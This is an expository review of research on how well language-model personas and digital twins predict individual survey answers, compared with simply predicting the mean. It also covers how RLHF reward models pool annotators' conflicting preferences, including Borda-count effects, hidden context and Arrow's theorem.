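Even a perfectly accurate model would produce a composite respondent for each subgroup and leave out everyone who gives a less common answer, because the target was the most common answer to each question. Jang and colleagues found that asking a model to describe the whole distribution of answers more than halved the error compared with combining the answers of many simulated people. A user who wants to know what Chinese Buddhists in Singapore think may therefore learn more by asking the model how their opinions are divided than by asking it to speak as one of them.

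## Simulated individuals who give the average answer

A simulated Chinese Buddhist represents a whole subgroup, but some researchers ask models to answer as one particular person. They put a description of the person, called a persona, in the prompt, followed by a question the person has already answered. They then check the model's prediction against the person's answer, which the model doesn't see. If the persona is very detailed, they often call the simulated person a digital twin. Comparing a model with whole countries can't test how well it predicts individuals, because it could match a country's average and still be wrong about everyone in it.

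For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans for an average of 2.4 hours each, over four sessions. The 500 questions covered personality, reasoning and attitudes to money, among other topics. The researchers built personas from most of the answers and held back 88 questions, which they asked again in the last session to see how consistently people answered.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, together called the Megastudy, on subjects such as privacy and hiring algorithms. They scored each prediction as 100 minus its distance from the person's answer on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 averaged 73.4 with no information about the person, 74.6 with 14 demographic facts and 74.8 with the full persona, so hundreds of facts about a person improved the predictions by only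 1.4 points. Random answers would have scored 62.9.

### Splitting an answer into parts

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, investigated why personas add so little by splitting each answer into parts.

Suppose people rate jazz from 0 to 100, and the average rating is 50. One participant answers 80, a deviation of 30 from the question's mean. A month later the same participant answers 70, a deviation of 20. If the participant's settled rating is 75, then 25 points of each deviation are stable signal. The rest is noise, which adds 5 points the first time and subtracts 5 the second. Suppose also that this participant's settled answers are on average 5 points above the mean across all questions. Then 5 of the 25 stable points are general, and the other 20 are specific to jazz. The first answer is therefore

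80 = 50 (mean) + 5 (general) + 20 (question-specific) + 5 (noise).

Two answers aren't enough to determine one person's settled rating, but thousands of pairs can show how large each part typically is. If the noise in the first answer is unrelated to the noise in the second, the correlation between the two deviations equals the stable share of their variance, because only the stable part is common to both. In Twin-2K-500, where the two answers were typically about four weeks apart, this share was 61.2%, with 6.4 percentage points from the general part and 54.8 from the question-specific part. The remaining 38.8% was noise. People who remembered their first answers would make the stable share look larger, but the gap between answers made remembering less likely.

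The question-specific part includes the effects of a person's general political outlook as well as personal quirks. A conservative may answer far above the mean on one policy and far below it on another. These deviations cancel out in the person's average, so the method counts them as question-specific.

### What shuffling leaves unchanged

Ahn and colleagues distinguish three levels of fidelity. A model has item-mean fidelity if its average prediction for each question matches the average human answer. It has distributional fidelity if its predictions also have the same spread and shape as the human answers. It has individual fidelity if each prediction matches the answer of the person it is meant to represent.

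Suppose three people answer 20, 50 and 80, and a model predicts all three answers exactly. If we shuffle the predictions so that the first person gets 50, the second 80 and the third 20, the mean and the distribution stay the same, but every prediction is wrong. A score that doesn't change after such a shuffle can't show how well a model predicts individuals' answers. On average, guessing a randomly chosen person's answer gives twice the squared error of guessing the mean. In this example, the mean squared error is 1,200 averaged over all possible shuffles, compared with 600 from predicting 50 for everyone.

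Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that support using models in place of people. By their criteria, 35 tested only whether models matched the average answer to each item, and 11 tested whether they matched the distribution of answers. The other six compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions, but they measured average error or agreement. A model can score well on these measures by giving everyone the same answer, and none of the six papers reported how well that would have scored.

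Correlations can also be misleading if researchers calculate them across questions for each person. Some questions get high answers from nearly everyone, so a model can score well by giving high answers to those questions. In the Megastudy, this correlation averaged 0.35 for the model and 0.42 for the mean answer of the other participants.

### The mean answer beats the model

Ahn and colleagues then tested published models on four datasets. The first two were the Megastudy and Twin-2K-500. The third, SocSci210, collects 210 social science experiments, 40 of which the model had not seen in training. The fourth paired a 2016 survey of American voters (ANES) with predictions by GPT-3. As a baseline, they predicted that each person would give the mean of other participants' answers to the same question.

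To measure individual fidelity, they subtracted each question's human mean from both the answers and the predictions, then squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations. This gives the share of the variance in people's deviations that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the mean answer | Variance in deviations explained | Spread of predictions, as a share of human spread |
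|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% | 63% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% | 58% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% | 99% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% | 49% |

The mean answer was more accurate than the model in all four datasets, including ANES, where the predictions varied almost exactly as much as the human answers did.

The predictions contain some information about individuals. The Megastudy predictions explained 4.4% of the variance. When the researchers randomly reassigned them to other people in the same study, they explained at most 0.036% across 10,000 reassignments. But the model varied its answers more than this small amount of information justified.

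Let V be the average squared error from giving everyone the mean, k the spread of the predictions divided by the human spread, and r the correlation between predicted and actual deviations. If the model has the right average for each question, its average squared error is

V(1 + k² − 2rk),

which is less than V only if k is less than 2r. In the Megastudy, r is about 0.24 after correcting the model's average for each question, so the predictions would need to have less than 48% of the human spread to beat the mean. They had about 63%. The digital twins were too similar to one another to pass for a real population, yet they differed too much to be good guesses about individuals. This is only a rough calculation, since 63% is a median across questions and the accuracy scores use the size of the error rather than its square.

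The baseline has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which aren't available for a new question. For this reason, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), which tested personas on a Dutch survey panel, left out comparisons with the majority's answer. A model that is less accurate than the mean could still be useful for estimating the mean answer to a new question, but its accuracy isn't evidence that it has captured anything specific to the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about models that predict people's personality scores from their writing. Most models' predictions stayed close to what they would have predicted for anyone, and GPT-4 was the clearest exception.

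### How much could a better model predict?

In Twin-2K-500, 61.2% of the variance is stable, and the model explained only 5.3%. Most of the deviations are therefore not noise, which leaves room for a model to do much better.

The model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. The earlier answers also contain noise, so we should expect one of them to recover only about 54.8/(54.8 + 38.8), or 59%, of that part. The 58% is therefore close to the most that a single earlier answer could recover. A digital twin can't use such answers, though, because its purpose is to answer questions that nobody has asked the person.

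The model also failed to use some of the information in the personas. Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to learn from other participants how the persona records relate to each answer. The regression explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% in the Megastudy, two to three times as much as the language models did. It had an advantage because it was trained on other people's answers to the target questions, which the models were not given. Still, its results show that the records contain more information about individuals than the models used. The 15.4% is only a quarter of the stable variance, and the records may not contain the information needed to predict the rest.

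Longer personas helped a little. GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variance in the Megastudy with no persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full records. Newer models did no better with the full records. GPT-5 explained 2.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 2.8%, though both have since been replaced.

### Fine-tuning restores the spread but not the people

Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. In the Megastudy, whose questions were not in the training data, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the question-specific part it recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance in deviations. A smaller model that Toubia and colleagues had fine-tuned showed the same pattern in Twin-2K-500. Its spread rose from 58% to 72%, and the part it recovered fell from 5.7% to 0.5%.

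The wider spread after fine-tuning doesn't show that the simulated people became more lifelike, because the added variation had little to do with how the real people differed. At 93% of the human spread, the predictions would need a correlation above 0.46 with the real answers to be more accurate than guessing the human mean for everyone. Fine-tuning also moved GPT-4.1's mean answers further from the human means, increasing the average gap per question from 8.6 to 20.3 points.

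Two models are too few to show that fine-tuning always does this. Peng and colleagues reported that their model became worse at following instructions, and Toubia and colleagues published few details about their training.

Fine-tuning can help with questions a model has trained on. In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations in the 170 studies used for its training, but only 0.7% in the 40 new ones. GPT-4o mini, without this training, explained 1.5% and 1.8% respectively.

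Training a model on a person's own writing may also make its answers less like that person's. In *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), small models trained on one person's texts became better at predicting that person's other documents and answered more multiple-choice questions correctly. But their answers matched the person's less well than before, especially where the person had made mistakes.

### Interviews with a thousand people

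The best-known favourable result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers put each full transcript into GPT-4o's prompt and asked the model to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. The model gave the person's answer 68.9% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.3% of the time. The simulated people, which the researchers call agents, were therefore 85% as accurate as the participants at reproducing the original answers.

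The 85% is the agents' accuracy divided by people's accuracy in matching their own answers, and a prediction that ignores the person can also score highly on this ratio. In a revised version of the study, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, removed 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions, and added a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The agents now matched 69.4% of answers, and people matched 79.5% of their own. The baseline matched 59.3%, which is 75% of the rate for people.

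On this survey, the agents closed half of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's own consistency. The model in Twin-2K-500 reached 89% of human consistency, higher than the agents' 85%, but the mean answer there reached 93%. The ratio depends so much on the questions that it can't show which of two models predicts people's answers better.

The interviews must contribute to the agents' success, because the same model did little better than always giving the most common answer when it had only demographic facts. Its answers then matched the person's 61% of the time and those of a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time. When Park and colleagues combined the interview with the person's answers to other survey questions, the model's answers matched the person's more often (73%) than the generic simulation's (64%).

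The questions also differ. The researchers estimate that the interviews state the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and give a basis for inferring the answers to another 40%. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The held-back questions in Twin-2K-500 came mainly from experiments on judgment and decision-making, and few facts about a person's life would reveal the answers.

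Park and colleagues' participants are a good test of this explanation because they also played five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' choices were off by 0.28 on average when the agents were given the interview, and by 0.29 when they were given the survey answers as well. Predicting the average choice for everyone also gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The same personas that worked for survey questions were therefore no better than the average choice at predicting how people played the games.

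A fine-tuned model reduced the error in the games to 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer, presumably one near the median, which does best on this error measure.

The results of Park and colleagues and of Ahn and colleagues are therefore compatible. A persona can contain a lot of information about someone's answers to one set of questions and almost none about their answers to another. Park and three co-authors have a commercial interest in the Park result as founders or shareholders of Simile, a company that develops such simulations, though they collected the data before the company existed.

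### Questions that a persona helps with

Ahn and colleagues found equally large differences between questions within Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about participants' own support for policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part (13.4 of 55.7 percentage points). On questions about how many other Americans support each policy, it recovered only 1.5 of 33.9 points. On the remaining 29 questions, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7. The overall figure of a tenth thus combines moderate success on people's own political views with almost none on the other questions.

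The voter survey shows a similar contrast. GPT-3 explained 21% of the variance in people's political ideology and 19% in their party identification, but only 5% in their interest in politics and 0.05% in their patriotism.

Personas don't necessarily help with politics in general. In the Megastudy, Peng and colleagues found weaker correlations than usual for political questions, and stronger ones for questions about personality, reasoning and technology. A persona probably helps when it contains something closely related to the question. One of the largest improvements was for a question about feeling a lack of control, where the correlation between predictions and answers rose from 0.11 with demographics to 0.56 with the full persona. The full persona included questionnaires on anxiety and depression, which may explain the improvement.

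Accuracy on that question barely changed, rising from 89.2 to 90.7. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen using an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model given full personas predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the second model's predictions show which person feels less in control.

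Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that researchers can use such predictions. If a model's predictions are always one point too high, a small survey of real people will reveal the error, and researchers can subtract it. The survey can also correct a model that gives everyone the wrong average, but it can't add information about who differs from whom. In their experiments, digital twins often reproduced average effects but revealed little about which people departed from them.

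A relevant persona can also lead a model to rely too heavily on stereotypes. The Pew Research Center tested simulated survey respondents in 2026. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. The errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults, according to Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*

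Park and colleagues measured how closely people's attitudes follow their political ideology. The average correlation was 0.26 for the participants and 0.57 for agents given only demographic facts, including ideology. These agents gave the expected conservative or liberal opinion far more consistently than the people they represented. Giving the agents the interview and survey answers as well reduced the correlation to 0.38, still well above the human figure.

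## A reward model trained on pooled preferences

Unlike a digital twin, which answers for one person, a chatbot has to serve everyone who uses it. Developers shape its answers partly by collecting preferences from many annotators and training one reward model on the pooled data. If the annotators want different things, the reward model's scores may not match what any of them wants.

### From comparisons to an assistant

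In RLHF, an annotator picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, usually written by the model that the developers want to improve. The reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the differences in score predict these choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

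The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, an answer that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. The training penalty is cross-entropy, as in pretraining, so it is lowest when the reward model's probabilities match how often annotators choose each answer.

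When the developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, they add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best trade-off between score and penalty is to multiply each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. If β is 0.1, a half-point lead over another answer multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 150, so a small difference in score can decide what nearly every user sees.

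A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO combines people's preferences in the same way.

### An average of places in a ranking

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. The main example is the annotator's identity. Another is the instructions the annotator followed, if developers combine data collected for different purposes.

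They prove that when context is hidden, the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count, a long-established voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning when a random annotator compares it with a random answer to the same prompt. The average includes the answer's comparison with itself, which counts as half a win.

This follows from how training fits the scores to the data. If an answer wins more often than its score predicts, raising the score reduces the penalty, and lowering it helps in the opposite case. At the best fit, each answer's total predicted wins against all the others therefore equal its total actual wins, so an answer that wins more often on average must have a higher score.

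The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from all the answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) stresses the last assumption. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the theorem to describe what RLHF does with people's preferences.

Suppose half the annotators rank four answers A, C, D, B and the other half rank them B, C, D, A. The annotators split evenly on every pair except C and D, where everyone prefers C.

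| Answer | Places in the two rankings | Average place | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2nd and 2nd | 2 | 0.625 |
| A | 1st and 4th | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 4th and 1st | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 3rd and 3rd | 3 | 0.375 |

C wins as everyone's second choice, although no annotator has the ranking that the reward model learns. The Borda count is a mean target, but it averages each answer's places in people's rankings instead of how much they like it.

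The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these choices are about 0.53 for C, 0 for A and B, and −0.53 for D. They give C a 63% chance of beating A, although the annotators are evenly split, and a 74% chance of beating D, although everyone prefers C. The reward model can't match both facts with one set of scores. If the language model originally wrote all four answers equally often and β is 0.1, it will write C about 99% of the time after training, whereas a mixture of the annotators' favourites would be half A and half B.

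### The answers that nobody chooses

C wins only because the annotators also saw D. Without D, the rankings are A > C > B and B > C > A, and all three answers tie.

A different fourth answer can make A win. Suppose that instead of D, the annotators see E, a slightly worse version of A that everyone ranks just below it. Half of them now rank the answers A, E, C, B and the other half B, C, A, E. A's Borda count is 0.625, and B and C have 0.5 each. Nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, but A wins because everyone ranks it above E. Developers usually generate the answers with a model, so the flawed answers that model tends to write can affect which good answer wins.

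Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center. They estimated how strongly different groups favoured each option, then calculated Borda counts with some options appearing more often than others in the comparisons. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the winner could change for 136. More data can't solve this problem because it doesn't come from chance.

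One of their examples uses answers from 5,101 people about how likely they are to consider an electric vehicle. The Borda winner is the second-lowest of the four levels of likelihood, which is the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people who lean towards neither party. The example shows how the calculation works, but it is an odd model of preferences for a chatbot's answers, because people who say they are "not at all likely" to consider an electric car are describing themselves rather than choosing an answer they would like everyone to get.

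### Votes and strength of preference

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% prefer other content by 1 unit of benefit, while 20% need the information about aid and prefer it by 10. Including it has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per person. But if everyone chooses what they prefer, the aid information loses 80% of its comparisons, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

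When people choose inconsistently, the pooled data partly reflects how strong their preferences are. If each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, those with a weak preference choose against it 27% of the time, while those with a strong one almost never do. The aid information is then chosen 41.5% of the time, so it still loses. That share would barely rise if the 20% needed the information a hundred times as much, because they already choose it almost every time.

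The Borda count doesn't always follow the majority either. In another example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, annotators value three answers as follows:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of annotators | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

X has by far the highest average value, and 60% of annotators prefer it to each of the others. But Y gets the highest score because annotators prefer it to Z 90% of the time.

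The 60% could get the answer they want by lying. If they claimed to prefer Z to Y, the Borda counts would be 0.57 for X, 0.53 for Z and 0.40 for Y, and X would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who want to influence a model have a reason to misreport their preferences. Paid annotators who see a few random pairs would struggle to coordinate this, but a large group of users rating a chatbot's answers might manage it.

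Pooling doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the learned ranking matches the average values if hidden context only adds the same kind of noise to each answer independently. Pooling causes distortion when people differ much more about some answers than about others, as with the aid information.

The average value isn't always a better target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But developers who do want to satisfy users on average can't assume that RLHF does so, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out.

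### Two camps or one indifferent group

A better algorithm can't recover how strongly people prefer an answer from data that records only which answer won. Suppose half of all annotators value an answer 3 units more than its rival and the other half value it 1 unit less, so on average it is better by 1 unit. If the values are instead 1 more and 3 less, it is worse by 1 unit. The answer wins half its comparisons in both cases, so any method that uses only the results must treat them alike and will be wrong in one.

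Pooled choices can also hide whether people disagree at all. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that an even split between two answers fits several quite different populations. Everyone may waver between the answers, half may firmly prefer each one, or nobody may have a preference and the form may force them to pick. They show that two extra kinds of data can tell these populations apart:

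| | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | People choose "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The difference between the first two columns of numbers measures stable disagreement. The same comparison showed that most of the disagreement in the Arabic sexism data was stable. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data.

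When people's choices between two answers split evenly, the right response depends on who is choosing. Two groups that firmly prefer different answers may each need their own, while people who waver or don't care can all receive the same one. A reward model trained on anonymous choices gives both answers the same score in each case.

An ICML 2026 position paper, *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, makes the same argument about whole groups. It simulated two groups with opposite preferences about five features of an answer and fitted one Bradley-Terry model to their combined choices. The preferences cancelled out, so the model gave almost no weight to any feature. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the combined population but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group. If these are errors in predicted probabilities, the model was typically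 off by about 9 percentage points for the combined population and 25 for each group. A developer who checked only the pooled predictions would think the model worked well.

This argument is strongest for a single pair of answers. With several pairs, the pattern of results can show that people differ. In the example with A, B, C and D, everyone prefers C to D, yet A ties with both. No single set of Bradley-Terry scores can produce this pattern, so the data can't come from one group that follows the formula. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered the preferences of two simulated annotators from choices that weren't labeled by annotator. But the researchers built into the model that there were two annotators and how they made choices, which developers don't know about real people.

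Asking for rankings of three or more answers also helps, according to *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Suppose half of people rank three answers in the order P, Q, R and half in the order R, Q, P. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Full rankings distinguish the two populations, because nobody in the first ranks Q first, while a third of people in the second do.

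### When the prompt reveals the context

The reward model can sometimes infer part of the hidden context from the prompt, much as a pretrained model infers an author from the text. A student who asks how to afford college probably wants to know about financial aid, so the reward model can learn to score answers with that information highly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues encountered this when they studied a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The prompts in the two parts differed so much that a reward model trained on both could use them to predict which standard applied. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite one.

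The researchers then tested the reward models on 187 prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness. The model trained on both scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, close to halfway between them. It was much less safe than the model trained on harmlessness alone, though that model was useless for judging helpfulness. Since the researchers deliberately removed the clue in the prompts, ordinary training on this dataset may have caused less of a problem.

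### How reward models score disputed answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, first released in 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined real disagreement in two datasets of human preferences. Four people compared each pair of answers in MultiPref, and three to five people rated each pair in HelpSteer2. Leaving out cases where all the preferences were slight, annotators disagreed about which answer was better for 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

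The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and attributed more than 75% of the disagreements partly to features such as length, complexity or an unclear request, so careless annotators were not the main cause. For instance, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

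Ideally, a reward model would give similar scores to two answers that divide people. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small difference in score could identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. On their measure, 1 means perfect identification and 0.5 means no better than guessing. The results for all the standard reward models, including two leading models of the time, were between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's choice, instead of only the majority's, didn't help.

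One reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed which was better, 1.22 points apart when they disagreed, and 0.86 points apart when most called the pair a tie. The gap for disputed pairs was about midway between the other two, and only very slightly closer to the gap for clear wins.

A reward model can give a large lead to an answer that barely wins among annotators. A likely reason is that it has to generalize from a few thousand examples. If annotators usually prefer detailed answers, it learns to reward detail, and it applies this even to pairs where people disagree about detail. The Borda theorem doesn't explain the large lead, because a Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data would usually give such an answer a small one.

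Language models used as judges have a similar problem. On MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the pairs people disagreed about and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when people disagreed (57.3%, against 64.6%). Replacing human annotators with such a judge would hide some of the disagreement before training begins.

### Simulated groups and real Malaysians

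*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately a pooled reward model predicts the choices of different groups, using 60 simulated annotators. A third of them preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. The pooled model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly overall, with 56.2% for the group it predicted best and about 40% for the other two. Training a separate model for each cluster of similar annotators raised overall accuracy to 67.9%.

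The study describes this as a majority dominating two minorities, but the three groups each had 20 members. The pooled model's accuracy was also indistinguishable from chance on a test of roughly 240 choices. A model that had learned what most annotators preferred would be right at least half the time, so this one had apparently learned very little. The separate models did better with less data each, which suggests that opposing preferences had cancelled out in the pooled data. But the researchers sorted annotators by the answers they liked, which gave the separate models information the pooled model never received.

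Shirali and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy when they trained larger models on choices by three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A standard reward model still agreed with the average of the three types' preferences on 89.6% of pairs. A method that used only choices on which all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked twenty Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts about local matters such as language, religion and work. Three people saw each prompt with three answers and marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people. Chua and colleagues conclude that choosing a single winner discards answers with majority support. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be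 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

Participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If each person had accepted each answer at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one answer with majority support, which is close to the 79% observed. The result therefore shows that people found most answers acceptable, but not that different people supported distinct points of view. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct points of view.

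Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model. A reward model gives second-choice answers lower scores but doesn't delete them, and two answers that people like almost equally should get nearly equal scores. The second-choice answers mostly disappear later, when developers train the language model to produce the highest-scoring answers.

### Compromise in a shared assistant

In the example with four answers, C may be the right choice if an assistant can give only one. Every annotator ranks it second, while half rank A last and the other half rank B last.

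Whether C is a good compromise depends on how much people like it. Suppose each person values their first choice at 10 and their last at 0. If everyone values C at 8, C averages 8, while A and B average only 5. If everyone values C at 1, A and B still average 5, and C would disappoint everybody. The rankings are identical, so the reward model would choose C either way.

Shirali and colleagues give an example of what they call "mediocrity promotion". One type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium-length ones. The medium summary has the highest Borda count, although the long and short summaries have a higher average value. "Mediocrity" is a harsh word for this result, because two of the three types would choose the medium summary over the long one, and two would choose it over the short one. If people choose according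 to the Bradley-Terry formula, as the example assumes, the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others.

The Malaysian data also support compromise in practice. For 106 of the 107 prompts, at least one answer was acceptable to two or more of the three people who judged it. When people accept many different answers, a shared assistant can serve them without identifying anyone's favourite.

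Shirali and colleagues think a single set of answers may be better than personalized ones where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist, but also warns that personalization can lead to manipulation and filter bubbles.

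Compromise is hardest when people have firm moral views that conflict. *Mission Impossible* (2026) argues that no single way of answering can then satisfy every group, and that combining their views can produce answers that none of them endorses. For example, a vague answer to a question about abortion might seem evasive to people on both sides.

An assistant can sometimes avoid choosing one interpretation of a request by asking what the user wants or by answering more than one version of the question. Zhang and colleagues tested an AI judge on responses to unclear requests. It gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked for clarification. Developers who rely on such a judge could train their assistant to stop asking.

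### Does Arrow's theorem apply?

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when people rank three or more options, the only rule for combining their rankings that meets a few reasonable conditions is to always copy the same person's ranking. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings and always produce a consistent ranking for the group. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must too. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how people order those two.

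*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that any voting rule for AI that meets the conditions must give all the authority to one person. In practice, RLHF avoids a dictator by breaking the condition about pairs. In the earlier example, removing D changed the order of C and A, even though nobody had changed their preference between the two.

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) explain why results about elections don't transfer directly to reward models. Voters usually rank a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas each annotator sees a small sample from an endless supply of possible answers. Annotators also may not be representative of the people who will use the assistant. The reward model must produce scores that extend to answers nobody has seen, rather than pick a single winner. They therefore rewrite some of social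 choice theory's conditions for reward models and argue that others hardly matter. They also reject the conclusion that Arrow's theorem makes democratic input hopeless, because the desirable conditions depend on the decision.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that people can disagree in every possible way, but their disagreements are often more limited. If people differ only in how long they want summaries to be, and each likes a summary less the further it is from their ideal length, majority votes produce a consistent ranking. *Alignment Needs Rule-Class Routing Before Preference Learning* (2026) similarly argues that combining preferences can help where the public's views converge but is unsafe for unrestricted disagreements about values. It therefore recommends that developers decide which questions are suitable before they collect any votes.

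A reward model can also rank an answer above one that everyone prefers, a failure that doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem. The Borda count never does this, but a reward model can lose that guarantee if it is too simple to score each answer independently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains a proof of this by Ge and colleagues for reward models that score answers with a weighted sum of fixed features. In their example, everyone prefers the same one of two nearly identical answers, but the weights that best fit all the other comparisons put the two in the wrong order. Large reward models learn their own features, which gives them more flexibility to avoid such mistakes.

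### Ratings without a preference behind them

Some annotators may have no preference for a reward model to misrepresent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research showing that people often answer survey questions without having an opinion, or form one on the spot. In PRISM, a large dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

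The researchers looked for cases where one person had rated very similar material more than once. In PRISM, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such cases, or 20%. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the share was 36%. That figure overstates how inconsistent people were, because more than half of the cases involved prompts that the researchers thought differed in harmfulness. When the prompts had the same meaning, a person's ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated the harmfulness of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

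Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material in PRISM. They judged that 25 showed no real preference and 14 showed a preference formed on the spot. Since they chose these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

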